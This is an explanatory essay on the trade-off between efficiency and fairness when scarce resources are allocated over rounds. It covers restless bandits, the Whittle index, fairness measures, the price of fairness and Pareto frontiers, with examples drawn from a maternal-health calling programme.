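# Efficiency and equity in the sequential allocation of scarce resources: what Pareto frontiers show

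## How scarce resources are allocated over time, and what counts as fair

Sequential allocation means giving out a limited resource in rounds, where each decision affects what is left or how people fare later. Health programmes, organ registries, housing services and food charities all do this, and a growing number leave part of the choice to an algorithm. For example, ARMMAN, a non-profit in India, runs mMitra, a service that sends pregnant women and new mothers short recorded health messages by phone. Many stop listening, and *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 22% drop out within three months. A live call from a health worker can bring a mother back, but the health workers have time for only a few calls. *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) describes a study with 23,003 participants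 in three groups. In the group for which an algorithm chose whom to phone, staff made an average of 225 calls a week.

Each week of such a programme is a round, and the number of calls, K, is the budget. A mother's state is whatever matters about her situation when the round begins. ARMMAN counts her as engaging if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds during the week, and as not engaging otherwise. A policy is a rule for choosing whom to call in each round, given what the staff know at that point. Each mother adds 1 to the total reward for every week she is engaging and 0 for every other week. This total, summed over all mothers, is the usual measure of efficiency. The utilitarian policy maximises it, however unevenly the benefit falls.

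The utilitarian policy maximizes total reward, so it may leave some mothers without a call for as long as they are enrolled. A fairness constraint, a condition that every permitted policy must meet, can prevent this but may reduce total reward. The share of total reward lost is called the price of fairness, and the policies with the best available combinations of reward and fairness form the Pareto frontier. Measuring the loss or drawing the frontier requires a model of the allocation and a definition of "fair", and the choices made in each affect the result.

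### What sequence adds to a one-off division

Dividing a fixed stock fairly is harder when people arrive over time than when they are all present at once. In *Sequential Fair Allocation*, Sinclair, Jain and colleagues (2021) study a food bank in New York State whose truck visits one site after another. The operator must decide how much to hand out at each stop without knowing how many people will be at the next. Suppose the truck carries 100 kg of food, 20 people wait at the first stop, and either 20 or 60 will be at the second. An equal share is 2.5 kg each if 20 people are at the second stop and 1.25 kg if 60 are. An operator who hands out 2.5 kg each and then meets 60 people has only 0.83 kg left for each of them. One who hands out 1.25 kg each and then meets only 20 can either give the second group three times as much as the first or drive home with 50 kg. In *Sequential Fair Resource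 Allocation under a Markov Decision Process Framework*, Hassanzadeh, Kreačić and colleagues (2023) try to manage the risk that stock held back for later arrivals goes to waste if they never come.

The phone programme has a new batch of calls each week, but the condition of the people it serves carries over from one week to the next. A mother may stop listening while the staff are busy with somebody else, or start again without any prompting, so the staff's choice this week changes the problem they face next week.

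Allocating resources over time also lets a service make up later for an early refusal, which complicates judgements of fairness. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) compares two schedules for shipping 80,000 vaccine doses to countries A and B. On the first, A receives 20,000 doses in each of the first two months and B receives the same in each of the last two. On the second, each country receives 10,000 a month for four months. Long-term fairness depends only on the final totals, so by that standard the two schedules are equally fair. Periodic fairness depends on the running totals at fixed intervals, and a monthly check favours the second schedule. Anytime fairness depends on the running totals after every decision.

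All of these checks require a record of who received what. Many methods for sequential problems keep no such record and measure fairness only in the current round, which *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) calls myopic fairness. Even with a perfect record, how much a later round can repair depends on the good. A late vaccine dose does not undo an infection, and two extra calls next month do not help a mother who has already blocked the programme's number.

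### The restless bandit

Researchers usually model the phone programme as a restless multi-armed bandit. The name comes from a gambler choosing which slot machine arm to pull. In the classic version, an arm changes only when it is pulled. *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (Niño-Mora, 2023) credits Gittins and Jones with discovering that this version has a simple exact solution when future rewards count for less than present ones: give each arm a score that depends on that arm alone, and always pull the arm with the highest score. Patients, however, can change even when nobody calls them. In 1988 the mathematician Peter Whittle let the unpulled arms change too, which makes them "restless", and allowed several pulls per round.

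Each patient is an arm, and a phone call is a pull. With two states, four probabilities describe a patient completely. Here are two invented patients:

| Chance of listening next week | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Has lapsed, gets no call | 10% | 10% |
| Has lapsed, gets a call | 50% | 60% |
| Is listening, gets no call | 90% | 50% |
| Is listening, gets a call | 95% | 55% |

Every week runs the same way. Staff look up who has been listening, choose at most K patients and phone them. Each patient then moves to her next state with the probability that fits her present state and whether she got a call, independently of the other patients. The programme counts its listeners, and the next week begins. The planner wants the policy that maximises

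E[ Σₜ βᵗ Σᵢ R(sᵢₜ) ], subject to Σᵢ aᵢₜ ≤ K in every week t.

Here sᵢₜ is the state of patient i in week t, and R is 1 if the patient is a listener and 0 otherwise. The action aᵢₜ is 1 if the patient gets a call and 0 if not. The factor β is slightly below 1, so later weeks count somewhat less.

Real programmes have to estimate the four probabilities. ARMMAN does so from old listening records and registration details such as age, education and income. Two states also describe health only coarsely, so *Whittle Index Policy for Three State Collapsing Bandits* (2026) adds a third to capture degrees of illness. Staff may learn a patient's state only when they reach her, so Niño-Mora and Pellitero García (2026), in *A belief-state restless bandit model for treatment adherence*, let the planner work with a probability x that the patient has lapsed. If p is her weekly chance of lapsing and q her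 chance of recovering unaided, a week without contact changes x to p + (1 − p − q)x, and after many such weeks the estimate settles near p/(p + q).

Solving this problem exactly is infeasible for any programme of realistic size. Patients compete for the same calls, now and in later weeks, so the best choice depends on every patient's state. A hundred patients with two possible states each have 2¹⁰⁰ joint states, roughly 10³⁰, and in each one a planner can allocate ten calls in about 17 trillion ways. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1999), in *The Complexity of Optimal Queuing Network Control*, proved that the restless bandit problem is complete for polynomial space. Niño-Mora notes that this is stronger evidence of intractability than NP-hardness, and that the problem stays hard even when the arms change deterministically.

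### The Whittle index

Whittle's way round the difficulty was to loosen the budget. Let the planner make K calls a week on average, instead of K in each particular week, and charge a price λ for every call. The patients then no longer compete directly, and the enormous problem falls apart into one small problem per patient: given her state, is a call worth λ? The Whittle index is the price at which the planner would be indifferent. In symbols,

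W(s) = the smallest λ for which Q(s, no call) ≥ Q(s, call),

where each Q is the best long-run value that can follow from that choice, net of what the planner pays for calls. (Many papers use a subsidy for not calling in place of a price for calling; the number is the same.) The planner then returns to the real budget and each week phones the K patients with the highest index.

If distant weeks count as much as near ones, the index for the two invented patients is the number of extra weeks of listening that a call produces on average. If both have lapsed, a call raises A's chance of listening next week by 40 percentage points. Without further calls, A is 80 points more likely to be listening next week if she is listening now than if she has lapsed, so the advantage shrinks by only a fifth each week. The call therefore adds 0.4 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …) = 0.4/0.2 = 2 weeks of listening. A call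 raises B's chance by more, 50 points, but the effect fades faster, so the same sum is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83 weeks, and A ranks far higher.

The method requires indexability, which means that as the price rises, the set of states in which a call is worthwhile can only shrink. Proving this for a given model can be hard. Even when it holds, the ranking is a heuristic. Weber and Weiss (1990), in *On an index policy for restless bandits*, showed that as the numbers of patients and calls grow together, the best possible reward per patient approaches that of Whittle's loosened problem. Under further technical conditions, the index policy's reward per patient also approaches it.

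A programme may not meet those further conditions. *Indexability is Not Enough for Whittle* (Ghosh, Nagaraj and colleagues, 2022) constructs an example of a phone programme with equal numbers of two kinds of patient and enough calls for half of all patients. A "greedy" patient responds to a first call, yields a reward of 1 for a single week, and then drops out whatever the programme does. A "reliable" patient yields slightly less per week, 1 − ε, but stays as long as the calls continue and leaves permanently after one week without a call. The index ranks the greedy patients first because it values one call at a time and their next week is worth slightly more. By the following week the reliable patients have left, and the greedy ones are about to drop out. The best policy earns at least (1 − ε)/(1 − β) times as much as the index policy, which is nearly 20 times as much when ε = 0.01 and β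 = 0.95. Researchers commonly use the Whittle policy in place of the utilitarian one in simulations, but it can fall far short of the true maximum.

### Why the same people keep coming first

In a programme with 100 patients like A, 100 like B and ten calls a week, about 30 A patients will be in a lapsed state in a typical week even if they get every call, three times as many as the staff can phone. Because lapsed A patients come first every week, B patients almost never get a call, even though nobody intended to exclude them and one call would raise a lapsed B patient's chance of listening from 10% to 60%.

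A neglected patient does not always gain priority as time passes. *Planning to Fairly Allocate* (Herlihy, Prins and colleagues, 2021) considers patients whose state the planner sees only on contact, so a patient's index changes with the time since she was last reached. A neglected patient could rise to the top of the ranking, but only if her index at some point overtakes another patient's. If one patient's lowest possible index is above another's highest, the first always ranks above the second, regardless of how long either has waited.

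The planner also cannot adjust the index to guarantee everyone a turn within a set number of weeks. Whittle's shortcut works because it scores each patient independently, but whether a patient ranks in the top K depends on all the others. If every patient moved to the top as her deadline approached, the planner would again have to break ties arbitrarily.

### Equal access and equal outcomes

People can agree that the B patients have a complaint but disagree about what it is. *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Killian, Jain and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an imagined diabetes programme that can send out three blood-sugar monitors a month. Group 1 patients are comfortable with technology, and their blood sugar falls quickly once they have a monitor. Group 2 patients also benefit, but less. Group 3 patients dislike the technology but are self-motivated, and their blood sugar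 falls with or without a monitor.

The utilitarian policy gives the monitors to group 1, and group 2 falls behind. Equal access, or fairness in who receives the resource, would give each group the same chance of a monitor, but the monitors given to group 3 would achieve almost nothing. Equal outcomes, or fairness in how people fare afterwards, requires the planner to consider what each group needs to reach healthy blood sugar. Group 3 needs no monitors, while group 2 needs them for about twice as long as comparable patients in group 1.

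Killian and colleagues take this as a reason to aim for equal outcomes. It is hard to disagree in their example, but the example favors their view because the group that lags does respond to help. Herlihy and colleagues choose equal access. They argue that a planner decides directly who gets an intervention but has only indirect influence over what happens next, and that people differ widely in how inclined they are to stick to a treatment, so evening out the results could greatly reduce total welfare. The two views differ most over people who fare badly and barely respond to help, because equalizing outcomes can require spending almost all of a service's resources on them, while equal access requires giving them their turn.

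Fairness also depends on whose access or outcomes count. Killian and colleagues compare averages across groups, but within each group they still give the monitors to the patients with the highest Whittle index, so a patient in a well-protected group can still never receive one.

### The fairness notions and their formulas

The simplest protection of access is a minimum chance of help. With n people and K units of help per round, it requires

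Pr(aᵢₜ = 1) ≥ ℓ for every person i and round t, where 0 < ℓ ≤ K/n.

With ten calls a week for 200 patients, each patient's guaranteed minimum chance of a call can be at most 5%, and at 5% the programme is a plain lottery. A 2% minimum uses four calls a week on average and leaves the planner free to direct the other six. The guarantee applies to patients' chances before the draw (ex ante), not to what they receive after it (ex post). If the programme draws afresh each week, a patient with a 2% chance has about a 35% chance of going a whole year without a call. Sinclair and colleagues give an extreme case, in which one unit for certain and ten units with probability 1/10 are equally fair ex ante. A service that wants an ex post guarantee can require at least one call every ν weeks, but with ten calls and 200 patients ν must be at least 20.

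Other notions of fairness apply to the benefits uᵢ that people or groups end up with. Killian and colleagues give a small example in which these notions lead to different allocations. Two groups share two units of a resource. A group that receives b units ends up with a benefit of 2b + 1 if it is the first group and 4(b + 1) if it is the second.

| Units to groups 1 and 2 | Benefits | Total | Smallest | Product | Gini index |
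|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 1 and 12 | 13 | 1 | 12 | 0.42 |
| 1 and 1 | 3 and 8 | 11 | 3 | 24 | 0.23 |
| 2 and 0 | 5 and 4 | 9 | 4 | 20 | 0.06 |

The utilitarian sum, Σᵢ uᵢ, is largest when group 2 gets both units. Max-min fairness maximises minᵢ uᵢ, the benefit to the worst-off group, and gives both units to group 1. Its weakness is that it keeps directing resources to the worst-off group even when that group gains almost nothing from them, no matter how much others would benefit.

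Proportional fairness, also known as Nash welfare, maximises the product Πᵢ uᵢ or, equivalently, Σᵢ log uᵢ. It splits the units evenly here because the objective depends on percentage changes in benefit. Moving one unit from group 2 to group 1 triples group 1's benefit and cuts group 2's by a third.

A single family of formulas, alpha-fairness, joins these three. It maximises

Σᵢ uᵢ^(1−α) / (1 − α) for α ≥ 0 and α ≠ 1, and Σᵢ log uᵢ for α = 1.

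At α = 0 this is the utilitarian sum, at α = 1 it is proportional fairness, and as α goes to infinity it approaches max-min fairness. Chen and Hooker (2020), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, interpret α as an exchange rate. If one person has four times the benefit of another, a small gain for the poorer person offsets a loss to the richer one that is 4^α times as large. That loss is the same size as the gain at α = 0, four times as large at α = 1, and sixteen times as large at α = 2. In the table, α = 2 already selects the max-min division. Chen and Hooker object that α has no meaning outside the formula, so a planner has little basis for choosing its value.

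Envy-freeness requires that nobody would prefer another person's share to their own:

uᵢ(xᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(xⱼ) for all i and j,

where xᵢ is what person i receives and uᵢ(x) is what a share x would be worth to that person. With one indivisible good and two people who want it, somebody must envy somebody, as *Fairness-Efficiency Tradeoffs in Dynamic Fair Division* (2019) observes. When people arrive in sequence, *Sequential Fair Allocation of Limited Resources under Stochastic Demands* (2020) adds, no rule can guarantee envy-freeness together with two other standard requirements: that no one could gain without someone else losing, and that everyone does at least as well as under an equal split.

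Sinclair and colleagues therefore measure the amount of envy. Hindsight envy is the largest value of uᵢ(xⱼ) − uᵢ(xᵢ) over all pairs. Counterfactual envy compares each person's share with their fair share, which is what they would have received if the operator had known all the demand in advance and divided fairly. It is the largest gap between what the two shares are worth to any one person. The truck operator who gave out 2.5 kg at the first stop and 0.83 kg at the second caused hindsight envy of 1.67 kg. The fair share was 1.25 kg, so counterfactual envy was also 1.25 kg. An operator who gives nobody anything causes no hindsight envy, so hindsight envy means little without a record of the food left over.

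The Gini index, familiar from statistics on income, summarises inequality in one number:

G = Σ |uᵢ − uⱼ| / (n Σᵢ uᵢ), where the upper sum runs over all pairs.

The Gini index is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one person in a large population has everything. A low value does not prove that a policy is good. If the planner in the table threw both units away, the groups would have 1 and 4, and the index would be 0.30, lower than the 0.42 of the utilitarian division, but group 1 would be no better off and group 2 would lose two thirds of its benefit. Chen and Hooker object more generally that equality gives no priority to those in need, since reducing inequality among millionaires can improve the index as much as helping the very poor. Killian and colleagues use the index to report results, but design their policies to maximise the smallest benefit or the product of the benefits.

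## Measuring what fairness costs in total reward

By 2010, researchers had designed flight schedules that could sharply cut the total cost of air traffic delays in the United States. The vast majority went unused, apparently because some airlines would have ended up worse off than before. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, used this case to motivate their formula for the price of fairness:

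price of fairness = (best total − fair total) / best total.

The price of fairness is 0 if fairness does not reduce the total benefit and close to 1 if it eliminates nearly all of it. In the two-group example from Killian and colleagues, b units give one group a benefit of 2b + 1 and the other a benefit of 4(b + 1), and the highest possible total is 13.

| Policy | Benefits of groups 1 and 2 | Total | Price of fairness | Share of achievable gain lost | Gini index |
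|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 and 12 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Nash welfare | 3 and 8 | 11 | 15.4% | 25% | 0.23 |
| Max-min | 5 and 4 | 9 | 30.8% | 50% | 0.06 |

Max-min fairness costs twice as much as Nash welfare here, and it also leaves the groups more nearly equal.

### A share of what?

The share of achievable gain lost is higher than the price because the groups do not start from zero. With no help at all they would have 1 and 4, a total of 5, so two units can add at most 8. The Nash split adds 6 and the max-min split adds 4, which means that they lose a quarter and a half of what the help could have achieved. The two measures are related by

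price = share of gain lost × (best total − no-help total) / best total.

When most people do well without help, the last factor is small and almost every policy has a low price. Suppose patients in a phone programme would reach 90% of the best total if nobody called them. Closing the programme would then have a price of only 10%, and any fairness rule that still did some good would have a lower price. The share of gain lost is therefore the better guide to how well a service uses its budget, while the price is the better guide to how much worse off people are overall. Herlihy and colleagues report their results as a share of the gain, with 0% for no help and 100% for the Whittle policy.

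Some researchers invert the fraction. *Settling PROPm and PROPavg in Graphical Resource Allocation* (2026) divides the best total by the best fair total, which gives 1.18 for the Nash split and 1.44 for max-min. A ratio r corresponds to a price of 1 − 1/r, so a ratio of 2 means half the total is lost. The same paper uses "price" to mean the largest such ratio over all possible problems. This worst case limits how large the loss from fairness can be in any problem, but a service usually wants to know the loss in its own programme.

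A fairness constraint may also permit several policies with different totals. If each group must get at least 3, both the Nash split and the max-min split comply. The price of fairness is usually computed from the one with the higher total, which gives 15.4%. *The Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods* (2019) adds a "strong" price of fairness, computed from the fair allocation with the lowest total, which would be 30.8% here. The strong price matters to a service that buys software guaranteed to meet the constraint but cannot control which permitted allocation the software produces.

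A percentage loss doesn't show the size of the programme. Losing 2% of 100,000 life-years means losing 2,000, far more than the 300 lost when a programme of 1,000 loses 30%. *Using Cost-Effectiveness Analysis to Address Health Equity Concerns* (Cookson, Mirelman and colleagues, 2017) describes the alternative of measuring how much health a fairer option gives up, in units such as quality-adjusted life-years, which weight each year of life by the person's health. One of its examples is a South African analysis by Cleary, Mooney and McIntyre of a rule that the public service must treat all eligible HIV patients or none. With a budget of $6–8 billion, the service would provide no antiretroviral therapy under this rule, although treating some of the patients would have produced more health. Stated this way, the health lost to avoid a two-tier service is much harder to accept than it might be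 as a percentage.

Cookson and colleagues also count the health that the same money would have produced elsewhere. This makes no difference when a fairness rule only moves a fixed number of calls from some patients to others, but it can matter a great deal when the service pays for fairness with extra funds. A programme that seems to favour the poor may do nothing for equity, or even harm it, if the money comes from another programme that the poor relied on more.

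### How the benefits are scaled, and whose they are

So far the planner has allocated only whole units. If the planner can divide units, or allocate them by lottery and count expected benefits, max-min fairness no longer requires choosing between benefits of (3, 8) and (5, 4). The planner can give group 1 about 1.83 units, so that both groups get a benefit of 4.67. The total is then 9.33, and the price of max-min fairness falls from 30.8% to 28.2%. The price of Nash welfare rises from 15.4% to 19.2%, because the product of the two benefits is now largest when group 1 gets 1.25 units and the benefits are 3.5 and 7.

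The max-min fair split also depends on how benefits are scaled. Bertsimas and colleagues first divide each group's benefit by the most that group could get, which is 5 for group 1 and 12 for group 2. Max-min fairness then gives both groups about 64% of their maximum, or benefits of 3.18 and 7.64. Total benefit is 16.8% below its maximum, a smaller loss than under Nash welfare. Nash welfare selects the same split on either scale, because rescaling one group's benefits multiplies the product of the two groups' benefits by the same constant for every split.

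Dividing each party's benefit by its maximum makes sense when the benefits have no common unit. It is harder to defend when they share one, such as years of life. A patient who could gain at most one month and gets it counts as fully served, while one who could gain ten years and gets five counts as only half served.

A planner who rescales the benefits must also decide whether to compute the total from the rescaled benefits or the original ones. Bertsimas and colleagues use the original benefits when the parties' maximums differ. If the planner in the example added up the rescaled benefits, a unit would be worth 2/5 to group 1 and 4/12 to group 2. The utilitarian policy would then give both units to group 1, and the division that reduced the total by 30.8% would no longer reduce it. Rescaling also affects worst-case results. *Approximability Landscape of Welfare Maximization within Fair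 Allocations* (2022) reports that the price ratio for a relaxed form of envy-freeness grows with the square root of the number of people when their valuations are on a common scale, and at least in proportion to that number when they are not.

Group size raises a similar problem. Suppose that group 1 is one person and group 2 is four people who share their group's benefit equally. In whole units, the three divisions give the person in group 1 and each person in group 2 benefits of 1 and 3, 3 and 2, or 5 and 1. Max-min fairness per person therefore selects the even split of the units, which gives up 15.4% of the maximum total reward, whereas max-min fairness per group gave up 30.8%. Killian and colleagues use averages per group member when they maximise the smallest benefit and when they compute the Gini index. Dividing by group size doesn't change which division maximises Nash welfare. In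 their model, Nash welfare favours small groups, because an extra unit tends to raise a small group's total by a larger percentage. They correct for this by resampling patients in the smaller groups until all groups are the same size, dividing the budget, and then scaling each group's share back to its real size.

Jabbari and Wang (2026) point out in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* that a small gap between group means does not ensure fairness to each member. It also does not rule out "fairness gerrymandering", where the chosen groups look equal while a subgroup within them does badly. Guaranteeing every person a given benefit reduces total reward by at least as much as guaranteeing every group that benefit on average, because any policy that does the first also does the second. A small loss of reward under group fairness may only mean that the rule protects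 few people.

### Before the draw and after it

Bertsimas and colleagues describe a planner who can give a whole resource to one of two people, who gets a benefit of 1 while the other gets 0, or split it, which gives each person a small benefit of ε. If ε is 0.05, splitting reduces the total benefit from 1 to 0.1, a loss of 90%. If the planner instead tosses a coin for the whole resource, each person has an expected benefit of 0.5 and the total stays at 1, but one of them still gets nothing.

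The coin toss is fair ex ante but unfair ex post. For max-min fairness, Dütting, Feldman and Molina (2026), in *Fair Prophets*, write the two objectives as

min E[uᵢ] (ex ante) and E[min uᵢ] (ex post).

The ex ante objective is the smallest expected benefit, and the ex post objective is the expected benefit of whoever turns out worst off. The utilitarian policy achieves the same best total in both cases, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Any difference in the total reward lost to fairness therefore comes from the fair policy.

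In the two-group example, a lottery can give each group an expected benefit of 4.67. Group 1 gets both units with probability 5/6, and otherwise each group gets one. This is the best possible policy ex ante, and its expected total reward is 28.2% below the maximum. After the draw, however, the worse-off group has either 4 or 3, an average of 3.83. Giving group 1 both units for certain is better ex post because the worse-off group always has 4, but total reward is then 30.8% below the maximum.

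The appropriate standard depends on how often people get another chance. *Forward-backward Contention Resolution Schemes for Fair Rationing* (2025) regards the ex post standard as well justified for one-time allocations. For a distributor that supplies the same vendors every week, it argues that the usual measure, the fraction of each vendor's total demand that the distributor meets, is close to an ex ante one. A weekly phone programme falls in between. Chances even out over many draws, but a patient with a 2% weekly chance of a call can easily go a year without one. An estimate of the reward lost to fairness that counts this patient as protected leaves out part of what the service has given up.

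### Horizon and discounting

The number of weeks a planner counts can change how much a fairness rule affects total reward, and even whether it raises or lowers it. Suppose a rule moves one call from A to B, the invented patients of the phone programme, when both have lapsed. This raises the expected number of listeners by 0.1 in the first week, but a call's effect lasts longer on A. Over two weeks, the move reduces listening by 0.02 weeks in total, and in the long run by about 1.17 weeks. With a weekly discount factor of 0.9, the long-run loss is about 0.65.

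A longer horizon can also reduce the reward lost to fairness. In Jabbari and Wang's model, a lender chooses among applicants from two groups. A successful loan earns money and raises the borrower's credit score, and a failed one does the opposite. The fairness constraint limits the gap between the groups' average scores. Some applicants are a bad risk today but likely to improve if they get a loan. Lending to them loses money over a single round, and in the worst case the price of fairness approaches 1 as the permitted gap shrinks to zero. Over many rounds, their scores rise, they become profitable, and the later gains far exceed the early losses.

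Jabbari and Wang simulated a million people over 100 rounds. A policy of lending wherever scores were likely to grow reduced the gap and earned more than a policy that maximised each round's profit. This does not show that fairness raises the best achievable total, because a policy that looks only one round ahead is a poor guide to the most that could be earned over 100. The model's assumptions also favour this result, since the lender can make unlimited loans and the total measures the lender's profit, not the borrowers' welfare. Still, the result is a good reason to distrust single-round estimates of the total reward lost to fairness wherever help now changes what people need later.

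The loss from fairness also depends on the period over which the fairness rule applies. *Enabling Long-term Fairness in Dynamic Resource Allocation* (2022) argues that requiring fairness over the whole horizon, rather than in every time slot, leaves room for more efficient allocations. Suppose the planner in the two-group example receives two new units in each of six rounds, and that benefits add up. Max-min fairness in every round reduces total benefit by 30.8%. If the rule applies over all six rounds together, the planner can give group 1 both units in five rounds and one unit in the other. Each group's benefit then averages 4.67 per round, and the loss is 28.2%. How much a service can reduce the loss this way depends on how freely it can change its decisions between rounds. *Fairness over Time in Dynamic Resource Allocation with an Application in Healthcare* (Lodi, Olivier and colleagues,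 2021) studies ambulances, where one round's decision restricts the next.

### Losses that fairness did not cause

One reason a fair policy may fall short of the best total, unrelated to fairness, is that the planner cannot see the future. Manshadi, Niazadeh and Rodilitz (2021), in *Fair Dynamic Rationing*, study an agency that must divide medical supplies among states whose requests arrive one after another, as the US Federal Emergency Management Agency had to in spring 2020. They take the smallest fraction of any state's request that the agency meets and divide it by the fraction the agency could have achieved had demand been certain. If supplies cover half of demand and the worst-served state gets 40% of its request, the policy scores 80%. Scarcity limits that state to 50%, and the further drop to 40% is due to uncertainty.

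The price of fairness should likewise be separated from the loss that comes from not knowing the future. Dütting and colleagues recall the classic result that a planner choosing one item from a sequence, even with no concern for fairness, can guarantee only half of the expected reward of a "prophet" who knows the whole sequence in advance. If a study used the prophet's total as its benchmark, a purely utilitarian policy could appear to have a price of fairness of nearly 50%.

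The planner's method is another source of loss. Herlihy and colleagues' algorithm, ProbFair, gives every patient a fixed chance of a call in each round. That chance depends on how patients tend to respond but not on their current state, whereas the Whittle policy uses the available information about that state. In simulations with 100 patients, 20 calls a round and 180 rounds, ProbFair kept 88.73% of the Whittle policy's gain when every patient had at least a 5.6% chance of a call, and 80.80% when the minimum was 10%. With no minimum, it kept 97.41%. Of the 11.3 points lost at the 5.6% minimum, about 2.6 are therefore due to the algorithm and about 8.7 to the constraint.

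This subtraction is approximate, because ignoring patients' states may do a different amount of harm once a minimum applies. A heuristic that did use their states and guaranteed each patient one call in every 18 rounds kept 90.79%. Its guarantee takes a different form but implies the same minimum of ten calls per patient over the 180 rounds.

The best total may itself be an estimate. The usual substitute is the Whittle policy's total, which may be too low and so understate the reward lost to fairness. In the phone programme that Ghosh and colleagues constructed, the Whittle policy earns about a twentieth of the true maximum, so a rule that happened to reserve the calls for the reliable patients would appear to increase the total greatly. The alternative is the value of Whittle's relaxed problem, where the budget holds only on average, which Killian and colleagues use to plan. This value is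 never below the true maximum, so it can overstate the loss. They prove that for identical patients the excess is less than (N − b)H, where N is the number of patients, b the number of calls per round and H the number of rounds. With 100 patients, 20 calls and 20 rounds, this bound is 1,600 out of a largest conceivable total of 2,000, which is too loose to be much help on its own. However, a study can compute the loss from its fair policy both ways, and the true loss lies between the two results.

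### Cost per unit of fairness

The price of fairness measures the loss in total reward but not how much fairness improves. In the two-group example, moving from the utilitarian split to the Nash split lowers total reward by 2 and raises the smallest benefit from 1 to 3, a loss of 1 unit for each unit the worse-off group gains. Moving from the Nash split to max-min lowers the total by another 2 but raises the smallest benefit only from 3 to 4, a loss of 2 units for each unit gained. By the Gini index, the two steps improve fairness by similar amounts, with falls of 0.20 and 0.17. By the Nash product, the second step is not an improvement, because the product drops from 24 to 20.

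Cookson and colleagues warn that absolute and relative measures of inequality can disagree in the same way. The gap between the two groups shrinks from 11 to 5 and then to 1, so the second step still narrows it considerably. The ratio of the larger benefit to the smaller falls from 12 to 2.7 and then to 1.25, so nearly all of the improvement in the ratio comes with the first step.

The gain lost per unit of fairness also depends on the starting point. Herlihy and colleagues measure unfairness by the earth mover's distance, which is the least amount of shifting needed to turn one distribution into another. They compare the number of calls each patient receives with what strict turn-taking would give, on a scale where turn-taking is 0 and the Whittle policy is 100. ProbFair scores 81.78 with the 5.6% minimum and 59.96 with the 10% minimum. Measured from the Whittle policy, the 5.6% minimum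 loses 6.2 points of gain for every ten points of distance, and the step from there to 10% loses only 3.6. Measured from ProbFair with no minimum, which scores about 104.6, the first step loses 3.8. Nearly all of the apparent difference between the two steps therefore came from counting the algorithm's own weakness as part of the loss from the first step.

### What a report must state

A report that gives the best total, the fair total and the no-help total in natural units lets its readers work out the price, the ratio and the share of gain lost for themselves. To make its price comparable with another, it must also state:

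- the fairness rule, the people or groups it protects, and any rescaling of their benefits or of the total;
- whether the rule applies before or after any draw, and in each round or over a longer period;
- the number of rounds and the discount factor;
- how the planner obtained the best total, and what the same planner achieves with the fairness rule switched off.

Because of these details, losses in some studies can't be compared directly. Herlihy and colleagues guarantee each patient a minimum chance of a call over 180 undiscounted rounds and report the share of the gain that remains. Killian and colleagues balance average outcomes between groups over 20 rounds and report the average reward itself. A 10% loss in one study would therefore not be equivalent to a 10% loss in the other.

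## How a Pareto frontier is built and read

The price of fairness compares one fair policy with the utilitarian one. A service that has not decided how much fairness it wants also needs to see the policies in between, and a Pareto frontier shows the worthwhile ones on one chart. Each policy is a point, with its fairness on the horizontal axis and its total reward on the vertical. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on both axes and better on at least one. The frontier consists of the policies that no available policy dominates.

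If we measure fairness in the earlier two-group example by the benefit to the worse-off group, the three ways to divide two whole units become the points (1, 13), (3, 11) and (4, 9). Each point further to the right is also lower, so all three are on the frontier. A planner can check three policies by hand, but a phone programme with a hundred patients has far too many to list, so the planner has to search.

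### Three sweeps

A weight sweep combines the two axes into a single score,

T(π) + w F(π),

where T is the total reward of policy π, F is its fairness and w is the fairness weight. The planner then:

1. chooses a range of weights, beginning with 0;
2. finds the policy with the highest score for each weight;
3. plots the fairness and total reward of every policy found;
4. tries more weights wherever two neighbouring points are far apart.

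In the example, the utilitarian policy scores 13 + w, the even split 11 + 3w, and the max-min policy 9 + 4w. The utilitarian policy scores highest when w is below 1, the even split when w is between 1 and 2, and the max-min policy when w is above 2.

A floor sweep treats total reward T(π) and fairness F(π) separately. The planner maximises T(π) subject to F(π) ≥ c, where the floor c is the minimum acceptable fairness, then raises c and solves again until no policy can meet the floor. When there are only a few policies, the quickest method is to set each new floor just above the fairness of the last policy found. If two policies tie on total reward, the planner should keep the fairer one, because it dominates the other.

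The last method needs no separate measure of fairness. The planner maximises a welfare function such as alpha-fairness, which already combines the total with a concern for the worse off, and raises α from 0 towards infinity. All three methods find the same policies here:

| Policy | Worst-off benefit, total | Fairness weight | Floor | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1, 13 | below 1 | up to 1 | below about 0.42 |
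| Even split | 3, 11 | 1 to 2 | above 1, up to 3 | about 0.42 to 1.82 |
| Max-min | 4, 9 | above 2 | above 3, up to 4 | above about 1.82 |

A floor is the easiest of the three settings to explain because it means every group gets at least 3. The weight is harder to explain because, as Chen and Hooker point out, it has no clear meaning when fairness and benefit are in different units. If the planner measures fairness as 1 minus the Gini index, the best of the same three policies changes at weights of about 10.2 and 11.6 instead of 1 and 2. A planner who tried only weights of 0, 5, 10 and 15 would miss the even split.

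Papers also write the weight in different ways. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation*, maximise (1 − β) times the total plus β times fairness. A β of 0.5 is equivalent to a weight of 1, and a β of 0.9 to a weight of 9.

Chen and Hooker prefer a parameter, Δ, measured in units of benefit, which they adapt from earlier work by Hooker and Williams. Anyone whose benefit is within Δ of the lowest counts as disadvantaged enough to deserve priority. At Δ = 0 the policy is utilitarian, and a very large Δ gives the worst off complete priority. Because Δ is in units of benefit, a health service could at least debate whether it should be one year of life or five.

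### The slope is the cost of a little more fairness

Suppose that a policy with fairness F\* and total T\* has the highest score at weight w. Any other policy, with fairness F and total T, must then satisfy T + wF ≤ T\* + wF\*, which rearranges to

T ≤ T\* − w(F − F\*).

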